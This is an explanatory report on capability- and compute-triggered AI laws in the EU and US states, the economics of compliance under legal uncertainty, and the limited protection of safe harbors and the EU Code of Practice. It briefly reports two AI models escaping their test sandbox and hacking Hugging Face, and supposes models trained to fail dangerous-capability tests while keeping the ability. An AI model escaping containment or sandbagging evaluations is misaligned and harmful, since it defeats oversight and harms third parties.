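# Safe harbors, advance rulings and codes of practice under capability-triggered AI rules

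## Why are capability-based AI rules hard to predict, and which tools promise certainty?

A capability trigger is a legal rule that imposes duties once an AI model reaches a stated level of ability. The European Union wrote one into its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws aimed at much the same small group of very powerful models, but they identify those models by the computing power used to train them. The duties largely overlap. Broadly, a company must assess whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe, manage that risk by a documented method, and report serious incidents to the government.

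Companies often find it hard to predict whether they will owe these duties for a particular model because of how models are made. The developer of a large language model first plans the project and reserves the computers. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for doing well at tasks such as writing code or solving science problems. No one can test what the finished model does until these stages are complete, and by then the developer has spent most of the money.

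### Duties that start before the measurements

EU law shows the gap between commitment and measurement especially clearly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act and intends to enforce it. They concern general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. They focus on the most capable of these, called systemic-risk models, whose providers have extra duties. The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers.

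On the Commission's reading, a provider should estimate its total computation before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate passes the legal threshold, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. If the estimate falls short, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected usage, because further training can push the total past the threshold. The model's "lifecycle" starts with the pretraining run, and a provider of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce risks throughout that lifecycle. A company can therefore have to notify the Commission before training begins, and start assessing and reducing risks on the first day of training, when nobody has yet been able to test the model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

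California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) imposes its main requirements later. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it has "initiated the training" of a large enough model, but the report it must publish about the model is due at or before deployment, according to the National Law Review. This gives the developer time to test first, but it also leaves a gap, which became visible in July 2026 when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's disclosure rules did not cover the incident, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

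California seems inclined to go further. In November 2026 its Governor released recommendations for independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The safety case for earlier duties is strong after the July incident, but they would require a developer to settle more legal questions while it still knows little about its model.

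### The triggers now on the books

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model can be classified as a systemic-risk model in two ways. The first is by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. The second is by Commission designation, if the Commission finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

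The definition behind the presumption is relative, so it is harder to predict than a fixed standard. The Commission expects the level to move as capabilities increase. A developer that wants to know whether its model will count must therefore forecast both what its own model will be able to do and what other companies' best models will be able to do by then. The second forecast depends on information that competitors keep secret.

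A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still fall within the category, because the figure only creates a presumption. The model can still have high-impact capabilities, or the Commission can designate it. The practical exposure is limited, because unless the Commission adopts further rules, a provider's duty to notify the Commission depends only on compute. When the Commission designates a model for its equivalent capabilities, the extra duties begin when it informs the provider.

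The American laws set no capability threshold. California's law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model, or begun to, and that together with its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue tests, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly says that a developer that meets only the compute test must issue a high-level transparency report, while large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The analysis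 gives the threshold for a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in harm.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that SB 53 inspired the New York and Illinois laws. Both states use the 10^26 figure and add revenue tests for some duties, and both laws take effect at the start of 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This shared design limits the consequences of a mistake about scope, because a developer that wrongly thinks it is exempt has mostly failed to publish or report something, rather than sold a prohibited product.

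None of these four laws imposes a duty once a model reaches a measured level of autonomy, meaning a tested ability to carry out long or difficult work without human help. Autonomy plays a minor part in the EU AI Act, where Annex XIII lists it among the many factors, such as model size and number of users, that the Commission weighs when it considers designating a model. But the Act sets no numerical threshold for autonomy, and no autonomy score obliges a provider to notify anyone.

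### Compute as a stand-in for ability

Lawmakers settled on computation because a developer can work it out beforehand. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (fragments of words) and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP,

slightly under the European threshold. With 20 trillion tokens the total is 1.2 × 10^25, and the presumption applies. Anyone with the project plan can do this sum before training starts. The European Commission values exactly this convenience, while calling training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

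The proxy can produce both false positives and false negatives. The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model that generates language or images is general-purpose. In its example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech exceeds that figure but falls outside the definition, because transcription is all it does well. Such errors are a nuisance to the developer, who has to explain why the figure gives the wrong result. Missing a dangerous model is worse for the public, and the evidence that this happens has recently become much stronger.

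Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relayed a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, which California's law also counts. If the figures are right, several of the most capable models in the world fall outside that law's definition of a frontier model.

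The finding covers only "most" models, and a reply to the same post observes that Anthropic's very largest models may well exceed 10^26 operations. One such model is enough to make the company a frontier developer, so SB 53 still applies to Anthropic. However, the company does not have to publish the report required for each new frontier model when a model stays below that threshold. The statement also proves little about Europe, where the threshold is ten times lower. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to be a systemic-risk model under EU rules but would fall below California's threshold.

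California's legislators acknowledged in their findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The findings do not address frontier models that fall below the threshold.

One remedy is to change the threshold. The Commission can adjust its thresholds and add benchmarks as algorithms and hardware improve, and the California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The Department must consider how well a developer can tell before training whether the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. All three considerations favor compute. But a threshold that closely tracks the technology may change between a model's planning and its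 release, so each change reduces the predictability that made compute appealing.

The other remedy is to measure ability directly. This targets what the law is meant to regulate, and it would have caught the models that Kaplan describes. Its weaknesses are the delay and the quality of the measurements. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, warned in 2025 that capability-based rules depend on accurate evaluations, and that the evaluations then available were "not on track" for the role people expected them to play. If a legal threshold depended on a noisy test result, a developer would be unsure of its legal position even after the test.

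Forecasting may offer some middle ground. Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, lets researchers estimate how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in basing limits on loss. An obvious one is that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, where a model learns much of what makes it useful or dangerous. These are proposals for voluntary restraint, and none of the four laws uses loss as a trigger.

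### The tools that promise certainty

A developer in this position would like someone with authority to tell it what its legal position is. Several legal devices partly meet that need, and people often call them all "safe harbors". Strictly, a safe harbor is a rule that protects a firm from some legal consequence, such as a fine, an investigation or a claim for damages, if the firm meets stated conditions. Its value depends on which consequences it covers and how easily the firm can tell that it has met the conditions.

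Under a presumption of conformity, a firm that follows a named standard counts as compliant unless someone proves otherwise. EU law attaches this presumption to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the Commission requests and publishes in the Official Journal. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 carries no such presumption, although many people compare it to a safe harbor. Following the code does make compliance easier to demonstrate.

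Under an affirmative defense, the accused firm must itself prove the facts that excuse it, such as that it had followed a recognized framework for managing risk. It can prepare this evidence years ahead, but it learns whether the evidence is good enough only after someone has brought a case.

An advance ruling is an authority's formal decision on how the law applies to a firm's stated facts, given before any dispute. Tax authorities have long issued them. The AI Act's closest equivalent is the Commission's decision on a provider's argument that its model should not count as a systemic-risk model despite exceeding the compute threshold. The same officials may give the same answer in informal advice, but without the same legal force.

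A regulatory sandbox is a supervised program in which a firm develops or tests a system under agreed conditions, with some relief from penalties or rules. (In computing, a sandbox is a sealed environment for testing software, and OpenAI's models escaped from this kind.) Finally, California has created a role for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to assess a developer's risk management. A law called SB 813 set up the scheme, which *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes as voluntary. If someone later sues the developer over harm from its AI, the assessment is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the developer's liability.

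These tools address different legal questions. A developer may want to know whether its model is in scope, whether its safety measures comply, how large a fine it risks, or whether private parties could win damages, and resolving one of these questions rarely resolves the others.

| Tool | Who gives the assurance | Does it bind? | What it covers | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office and a board of member states, which assess the Code | No, but the Commission focuses its checks on adherence | Complying; possibly the size of a fine | Now, until harmonised standards replace it |
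| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies and the Commission | Yes, unless someone shows the contrary | Complying | After publication in the Official Journal |
| Decision on a contested classification (EU) | The Commission | Yes, while the stated facts hold | Being in scope | After notification, possibly before training ends |
| Informal cooperation (EU) | AI Office staff | No | Being in scope; complying | During training |
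| Regulatory sandbox | The supervising authority | On the agreed terms | Some fines or rules | During the agreed trial |
| IVO assessment (California) | A licensed private body | No, but a court may consider it | Private lawsuits | Once the state has licensed IVOs; its criteria are due by 1 May 2027 |
| Affirmative defense | A court | Yes, in the case at hand | Whatever liability the statute names | After a case begins |

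Developers can rarely get assurance that is both early and binding. The AI Office encourages informal cooperation while a model is still in training, when a developer can change course at the lowest cost, but what the Office says at that stage does not bind the Commission. A court's judgment on an affirmative defense is binding but comes years too late to affect the design. A Commission decision on classification comes closest to being both, but a provider that requests one must meet the extra duties while it waits, and a favorable decision would still leave it exposed to private claims under national liability law.

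## How does legal uncertainty change what developers do, and what does a safe harbor change?

A developer that cannot get an early, binding answer about what the law requires can either do everything it might require or do nothing and risk a fine. Scholars of law and economics, the field that studies how legal rules change the behavior of self-interested parties, have analyzed this choice since the 1980s. The early papers deal with antitrust, accidents and securities fraud, but their reasoning applies to capability triggers with little change.

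### Rules and standards

Lawmakers decide how much uncertainty to create when they choose between a rule, such as a speed limit, and a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is set. Lawmakers set a rule's content before people act, while a court or agency sets a standard's content afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more to comply with and enforce, because each firm must guess how an official will apply them and the official must then work out the answer. People are more likely to follow a rule than a standard when they can cheaply find out how the rule applies to their plans.

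The AI Act's compute threshold is a rule, and its definition of high-impact capabilities is a standard. Kaplow also separates timing from complexity, since a rule can run to many pages and a standard can be one word. A numerical capability trigger would therefore still be a rule, even if it consisted of many tests with a pass mark for each. But a developer cannot test a model it has not yet trained, so the trigger would lose most of a rule's advantage and, until the tests are run, have much the same effect as a standard.

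### Why uncertainty cuts both ways

Later writers usually credit Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) with the point that legal uncertainty can either raise or lower compliance. Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, already contains the mathematics behind this point.

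One of their illustrations is a railroad whose sparks may set fire to neighboring fields. The railroad chooses a level of risk, x. More risk saves it money, a benefit B(x), and imposes expected costs L(x) on the neighbors. The best level for society, x*, is the point where a little more risk would save the railroad exactly what it cost the neighbors. If the railroad knew that a court would draw the line at x*, it would choose x*. Suppose instead that it knows only F(x), the probability that a court will find a given level of risk excessive, and that it must pay for all the expected harm if it loses. Its expected payoff is

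B(x) − F(x)L(x).

Starting from x*, the payoff from taking slightly more risk is

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*),

where the primes mark rates of change. The part before the minus sign is a temptation to do too little: the court may let the railroad off, and the neighbors will then bear the extra cost. This is the familiar problem of the criminal who may not be caught. The part after the minus sign works against it. Extra risk also makes liability more likely, and a liable railroad pays for the whole harm, including the part it would have caused at x*. If this effect is larger, the railroad takes more care than is worthwhile.

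Errors in both directions do not cancel out. In Calfee and Craswell's railroad example, the court's mistakes fall evenly on either side of x*, yet the railroad still overcomplies unless x* is very close to zero. Undercompliance is most likely where proper care would remove almost all the risk of an accident. The size of the accident does not affect this result, because it multiplies both parts of the expression. Undercompliance may therefore be a concern for AI law, where the acceptable chance of a catastrophe is presumably tiny. But the analysis assumes that a liable firm pays for the full harm, and no AI developer could pay for the worst catastrophes.

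How a firm responds to legal uncertainty depends a good deal on the penalty formula. If a liable firm pays only for the harm beyond what the law allowed, a slight violation costs it almost nothing, so it has no incentive to overcomply and is tempted only to do too little. If it must pay for all the harm, risk aversion encourages overcompliance, because a risk-averse firm will spend more to reduce its chance of being found liable.

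Firms dislike legal uncertainty even when it barely changes their behavior. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that when the law becomes vaguer, a firm already doing what suits it best gains very little by adjusting its effort, but the greater chance of a regulator's disapproval harms it directly. They think this explains why large, well-advised companies will accept less favorable rules if they are clear. A summary of their work, the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), links this result to targeted enforcement, where larger departures from the law are more likely to draw a regulator's attention. An AI regulator with few staff would probably enforce the law this way.

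### A hypothetical eight-hour trigger

In this hypothetical example, a law's duties begin when a model reaches a time horizon of 8 hours, meaning that it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 8 hours. The regulator measures the horizon with a test that multiplies the true value by a lognormal error, and 95% of results fall between half the true horizon and double it. A developer that ignores the duties is fined 15 million euros if its model tests above 8 hours. Complying costs 3 million euros and removes the risk of a fine. The developer knows its model's true horizon and cares only about expected cost.

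On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation of the error is ln 2 / 1.96, or about 0.354. A model with a true horizon of 6 hours lies ln(8/6) / 0.354 = 0.81 standard deviations below the 8-hour threshold, so it has about a 21% chance of testing above it. The expected fine is 0.21 × 15 million, or about 3.1 million euros. That is slightly more than the duties cost, so the developer performs them even though it does not owe them.

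A 10-hour model is well over the line and has about a 74% chance of testing above it. If the regulator checks every model, the expected fine is about 11 million euros and the developer complies, as it should. If the regulator checks only one model in four, the expected fine falls to about 2.8 million euros and the developer doesn't comply.

In this example the developer knows where the line is, but the measurement is noisy. The railroad in Calfee and Craswell's example does not know where the line is, but they note that both kinds of uncertainty have the same marginal effect on incentives. The railroad also chooses how much risk to run, and a developer can do something similar by limiting its model's capability. Cutting the horizon from 6 hours to 5 would lower the expected fine from 3.1 million euros to about 1.4 million. The developer would then skip the duties, and the public would lose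 useful capability that the law was not meant to discourage.

A larger fine, the textbook remedy for weak detection, can bring back needless compliance. If the regulator checks one model in four, it can multiply the fine by four, to 60 million euros. The 10-hour developer then complies, but the 6-hour developer again faces an expected fine of 3.1 million euros and complies needlessly. Calfee and Craswell found that the usual formula, which multiplies the penalty by one over the probability of punishment, is right only in special cases, and that the right multiplier can be less than one. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, likewise finds that the best penalty may be higher or lower than the one given by the usual formula, depending on the penalty regime.

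Larger companies also have more reason to comply, because the EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover. A company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could be fined up to 300 million. The developer of a 10-hour model would then risk not complying only if it expected the regulator to check fewer than about one model in 70. A 4-hour model is at half the legal line but has a 2.5% chance of testing above it. If the regulator checks every model, the expected fine is 7.5 million euros, so the developer would comply too. The regulator may impose much less than the maximum, but for the largest companies, needless compliance seems a more likely error than wrongly failing to comply.

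A more accurate test does better than a larger fine. If 95% of results fell within a factor of 1.5 of the true horizon and the penalty stayed the same, the 6-hour model's expected fine would drop to about 1.2 million euros under full checking, and its developer would stop complying needlessly. The 10-hour model's expected fine would rise to about 3.2 million euros even with one check in four, and its developer would comply. However, a legislature cannot make tests more accurate just by requiring it, and Open Philanthropy's warning about the state of capability evaluations applies here.

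### Adding a safe harbor

A safe harbor leaves the noisy test in place and gives the developer a way around it. *Safe Harbors in Tax Law* (Cauble 2015) compares such provisions with rules and standards, and treats presumptions as related hybrids. The Next Web gives the example of a law that forbids reckless driving, a vague standard, but adds that driving below 25 miles per hour is never reckless and driving above 90 always is. A court must still judge cases between those speeds. *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (Morse 2016) uses "sure shipwreck" for a provision like the 90-mile-per-hour limit, which declares that specified conduct breaks the law.

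The regulator in the eight-hour example could offer full protection from the fine to any developer that takes a shorter list of measures costing 1 million euros.

| Model | Share of models checked | Expected fine for doing nothing | Choice without the harbor | Choice with the harbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-hour | All | 3.1 million euros | Full duties | Harbor |
| 6-hour | One in four | 0.8 million euros | Nothing | Nothing |
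| 10-hour | All | 11.0 million euros | Full duties | Harbor |
| 10-hour | One in four | 2.8 million euros | Nothing | Harbor |

Three of the four developers take the harbor, and the public's interest differs in each case. For the 6-hour model under full checking, the harbor saves 2 million euros of work that the law never required. For the 10-hour model under light checking, the developer takes measures where it would otherwise take none, which is worthwhile if they prevent more than 1 million euros of expected harm. For the 10-hour model under full checking, the harbor replaces the full duties with a cheaper set, so the public gains only if the lost protection is worth less than the 2 million euros saved.

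Suppose that the full duties would cost 3 million euros and prevent 12 million euros of expected harm from the 10-hour model, while the harbor's measures would cost 1 million and prevent 5 million. Under light checking, the harbor produces a net gain of 4 million euros, because the developer would otherwise have done nothing. Under full checking, it produces a net loss of 5 million, because the developer would otherwise have carried out the full duties, for a net gain of 9 million. To break even under full checking, the harbor's measures would have to prevent 10 million euros of harm.

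The better the enforcement, the more protection the public loses from a lenient harbor. The 10-hour developer prefers the harbor to a gamble once the regulator checks more than about 9% of models. Without a harbor, it would perform the full duties once that rate passed about 27%. The harbor therefore adds protection between those two rates and reduces it above 27%. It can also create needless work, because the 6-hour developer takes the harbor at any rate above about 32%, but without one would do nothing until the rate reached about 96%.

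Weak enforcement also limits how much a safe harbor can require. If the chance of a check is one in four, the 10-hour developer will pay at most 2.8 million euros for certainty. If the harbor's measures cost more than that, it will stay outside and risk enforcement. A regulator that wants a demanding safe harbor must therefore credibly threaten enforcement against developers outside it.

### Crowding at the minimum

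A safe harbor moves developers' conduct toward the minimum it requires, from both above and below. Once a developer has met the harbor's conditions, further safety spending gives it no more protection from the fine. If meeting the conditions costs 1 million euros, a developer that would have spent 2 million on safety for legal reasons can stop at 1 million, while one that would have spent nothing has a reason to spend 1 million.

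People prefer to stay inside a safe harbor, where they do not have to argue that their conduct is legal, even when conduct outside it may be legal too. *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (University of Texas School of Law, 2025), an interview with Susan Morse, gives an example from lobbying. If the government promises not to question lobbyists who spend up to $10 on food and drink for an official, they tend to spend exactly $10. Morse, who practiced tax law for eight years, also saw clients reshape merger deals to fit a safe harbor even though the law did not require it.

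A sure shipwreck, a rule that defines certain conduct as always a violation, removes the worst conduct but leaves the uncertainty above it. A safe harbor removes that uncertainty, and with it some of the reason to do more than the minimum. Dalhousie University's *convergence versus bunching* (2015), a short notice of Morse's article, identifies this difference in incentives as the article's main argument. In the eight-hour example, the regulator could declare that releasing a model near the line without a published risk assessment is always a violation, and fine every offender. If the assessment costs 100,000 euros, the 10-hour developer facing one check in four will publish it but still gamble on the remaining duties, at a total expected cost of about 2.9 million euros, so the rule improves its conduct only modestly. However, the rule gives a developer facing full checking no reason to do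 less, because publishing the assessment doesn't protect it from penalties for neglecting the other duties.

Regulators can combine a safe harbor with a rule that defines clear violations. For example, they could treat a missing risk assessment as a violation and protect only developers that do considerably more than the assessment. The general standard would still apply to developers in between, just as a reasonable-speed standard would still apply between 25 and 90 miles per hour if the law treated anything slower as reasonable and anything faster as a violation.

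### Documents or results

How far a safe harbor reduces risk depends on what a firm must show to qualify. Under a process-based harbor, the firm must follow a procedure or produce certain documents. The US government's E-Verify service works this way: an employer that checks a new worker's legal status against the database faces no penalty even if the worker later proves ineligible. California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about hazardous chemicals, has a similar provision that protects a business whether or not anyone reads its warning. According to Hunton's *Challenges in Complying with New Proposition 65 Regulations*, a business that uses the prescribed wording and delivery method counts as compliant and is unlikely to receive even a preliminary notice of violation.

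For an AI developer, the equivalent might be to publish a risk framework, run a named set of tests and keep records of the results. Much of the EU Code of Practice consists of measures of this kind. The developer can plan them before training and be certain that it will qualify for the safe harbor. The public bears the risk that the developer does all of this and the model is still dangerous.

A results-based harbor instead requires an outcome, such as a monitoring system that catches a stated share of sabotage attempts. This fits the law's purpose more closely, but it brings back the measurement problem. Suppose a developer that spends the 1 million euros has an 80% chance of passing the outcome test, and has no time left to perform the full duties if it fails. For the 10-hour model under full checking, the harbor now costs 1 million plus a 20% chance of facing the expected fine of 11 million,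 or about 3.2 million, so its developer chooses the full duties. The 6-hour developer still takes the harbor, at an expected cost of about 1.6 million. The harbor sorts the two models correctly at this pass rate, but at 95% its cost to the 10-hour developer falls to about 1.6 million, and that developer takes it too.

Firms can also meet a requirement in ways that defeat its purpose. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that their special education policies would not attract an audit if no more than 8.5% of their students were in such programs. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%, though the need for these programs probably did not fall by a quarter. The agency withdrew its policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand. The US Department of Education offered colleges protection if the balance of women and men in their sports teams roughly matched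 the student body, and some colleges moved toward that balance by cutting men's wrestling and gymnastics. A developer whose model must score below a limit on tests of dangerous ability might similarly train it to fail the test questions while leaving the ability intact.

A safe harbor based on documents suits hazards that nobody can yet measure well, provided that someone competent reads the documents. One based on test results suits hazards with a reliable test that developers cannot easily game, but such tests are scarce for the most serious risks from AI.

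### Costs and benefits beyond the fine

The eight-hour example compares one fine with the cost of complying, and some of its results depend on small differences. The 10-hour developer with a one-in-four chance of being checked saves only about 240,000 euros by ignoring its duties, so even a slight expected loss of reputation or customers would lead it to comply.

Private lawsuits could matter more, since protection from a fine does not necessarily cover them. A developer that qualifies for the harbor should still perform the full duties if they would reduce its expected damages by over 2 million euros more than the harbor's measures would. A harbor that also blocks private claims removes this incentive, so the public should ask for much more in return.

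The example also assumes that the developer knows its model's true horizon, which it cannot know before training. If its forecast is as uncertain as the test, and the two errors are independent, the chance of testing above the line rises from 21% to about 28% for a model forecast at 6 hours, and falls from 74% to about 67% for one forecast at 10. The extra uncertainty gives a developer more reason to overcomply if its forecast is below the line, and more reason to gamble if it is above. This makes a harbor that the developer can enter before training worth more to a cautious firm.

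Morse (2025) warns in *The Truth About Safe Harbors* that a safe harbor can also harm those outside it when intermediaries treat anything it doesn't cover as illegal. Some employers, for example, may refuse anyone whom E-Verify cannot confirm, including legal workers with misspelled names, because checking other documents takes time. Similarly, an insurer or corporate customer might insist on the exact paperwork a safe harbor specifies and turn away a small developer that manages the same risks another way.

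A safe harbor could also help the regulator learn. Developers that enter it may have to hand over test results, including results for models just below the line, whereas developers that gamble submit nothing. The regulator can use these results to improve its test or move the threshold, and the 1 million euros that a 6-hour developer spends is then not entirely wasted. But Kaplow's account implies that a standard gets its content from decisions about particular conduct. If nearly every developer uses the harbor, few disputes will be decided, and the law outside it will stay as vague as it was.

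## What protection does signing the EU Code of Practice give?

Signing the EU Code of Practice gives a developer a recognized way to show that it complies with the AI Act, and a promise from the Commission about how it will supervise the developer. Signing does not create the presumption of conformity that comes with harmonised standards, though people often assume it does.

The Commission has encouraged the confusion by presenting the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Parliament and the member states were clearer when they amended the AI Act in July 2026. They wrote in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

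### What the missing presumption would do

Suppose the AI Office doubts that a developer tested its model carefully enough for its ability to help with cyberattacks. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard for such tests, it would be presumed compliant, and the Commission would have to show why the tests fell short of the law. A signatory to the Code can only offer its adherence as evidence, and the Commission decides whether that evidence is good enough.

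In practice the gap is probably narrower. The Commission and the Board, a body of member-state representatives, have already judged the Code adequate, so the Commission would find it awkward to argue that a company that fully followed the Code still broke the law. Most disputes will therefore probably be about whether the company did follow it. The presumption would help most where a text is precise enough for a developer to prove compliance.

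No developer can get the presumption today, because by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. Its experience with high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act that includes AI used as a safety component in some products, suggests a long wait. The European Parliament's researchers report that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request. At that pace, a request made now would produce its first standard in 2030. The drafters might go faster because they could start from the Code, but developers will still release several generations of models before the first standard appears.

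According to its guidelines, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies respond to a request late or with poor work. It has made no request, so it can't use this option yet either.

### What a signatory gets

Article 53 of the AI Act sets the duties of all providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models, Article 56 deals with codes of practice, and Article 101 deals with fines. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available.

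Signing the Code does little by itself, since most of the benefits depend on what the company does afterwards. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office treats a signature as a signal that the provider intends to adhere to the Code. To sign, a senior executive fills in a form and emails it.

The most useful benefit of signing is that it narrows what the regulator checks. Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which is a very open-ended duty. For companies that adhere to the Code, the European Commission promises to "focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence". A signatory can therefore prepare for an inspection by working through a known list of measures, and can do much of this before training starts.

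"Focus" still leaves the Commission free to look at other things. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, if necessary through access to its source code. Neither power has an exception for signatories. The Office can evaluate a model when the documents it has received are insufficient to judge compliance. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, even if it has no complaint about the provider's conduct.

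Signatories can probably expect fewer information requests, though the Commission has never quite promised this and has only warned non-signatories to expect more. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were generally expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

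The assurance about fines is also qualified. The European Commission "may" treat commitments that a company has implemented in line with the Code as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. A company that signed but implemented nothing therefore can't rely on this assurance. The guidelines don't specify how much a fine would be reduced, and a reduction matters only after the Commission has found an infringement.

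In a made-up example, a developer faces a 10% chance that the Commission will find an infringement and fine it 60 million euros, for an expected cost of 6 million. If signing reduced the fine by a quarter and did nothing else, the expected cost would fall to 4.5 million. If it instead halved the chance of an adverse finding, because the developer knew what evidence the AI Office wanted to see, the expected cost would fall to 3 million. With both effects, it would be 2.25 million. On these figures, knowing what to prepare saves twice as much as the reduced fine.

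Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help companies apply the Code consistently, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company unsure what a measure requires can learn there how its competitors and the regulator understand it.

Article 56(7) lets a provider with no systemic-risk model sign up to the systemic-risk commitments, so a developer can join before it knows whether its model will pass the compute threshold. A company planning a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, could adopt the full Code before training and have its procedures in place if the total exceeded it. Signing would not settle whether the model was in scope, but it would make the consequences of a wrong guess less serious.

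### Where the Code's authority comes from

Independent experts drafted the Code, so it needed some official step before a company could rely on it. The old wording of Article 56(6) of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, provided for two. The first was an adequacy assessment, in which the AI Office and the Board judged whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and published their conclusion. The Commission could also "approve" a code by an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts under a procedure involving the member states, and so give the code "general validity within the Union".

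The Commission confirmed the Code's adequacy assessment on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect. The assessment covers whether following the Code as written would meet the legal duties. It doesn't cover any company's practices, so a signatory can't cite it as proof that its own tests or safeguards are good enough.

The Act never explained what general validity would mean for a company that had refused to sign. On one reading, the Code would have become the only accepted way to comply, making a voluntary code close to compulsory. The European Union's 2026 regulation ended that possibility by replacing Article 56(6), with effect from 27 July 2026, and removing the power to approve a code by implementing act. The legislators reasoned that a code with such limited legal effect did not need an implementing act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines still mention the power, so they are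 out of date on this point.

The new paragraph also moves the adequacy assessment from the AI Office and the Board to the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Since the AI Office is part of the Commission, the practical change may be small. The regulation did not change Articles 53, 55 or 101, so the benefits of adherence and the maximum fines are the same.

The amendment left a loose end. Article 89, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, still tells the AI Office to monitor adherence to "approved codes of practice", although the only procedure that the Act called approval no longer exists. A determined lawyer could argue that no approved code exists and that adherence therefore has no legal effect. The argument would probably fail, because the legislators wrote in the preamble that providers should be able to rely on a code assessed as adequate. A preamble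 guides how courts read a law but creates no rights by itself. (This one cites Article 54(2), apparently in place of 55(2).)

The European Commission calls the Code a "temporary tool" that serves until harmonised standards are ready. Until then, the Commission must keep evaluating whether the Code achieves its objectives, and the new Article 56(6) gives signatories no grace period if a later assessment is unfavourable. Because standards are progressing slowly, the Code seems likely to last fairly long, but a developer planning a model for 2029 can't be sure that today's text will still apply.

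### The lenient first year

Early signatories got some extra protection. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, the Commission said that during that year the AI Office would not consider signatories in breach of the Code if they did not implement all commitments immediately. The Office would assume good faith and work with them toward full compliance.

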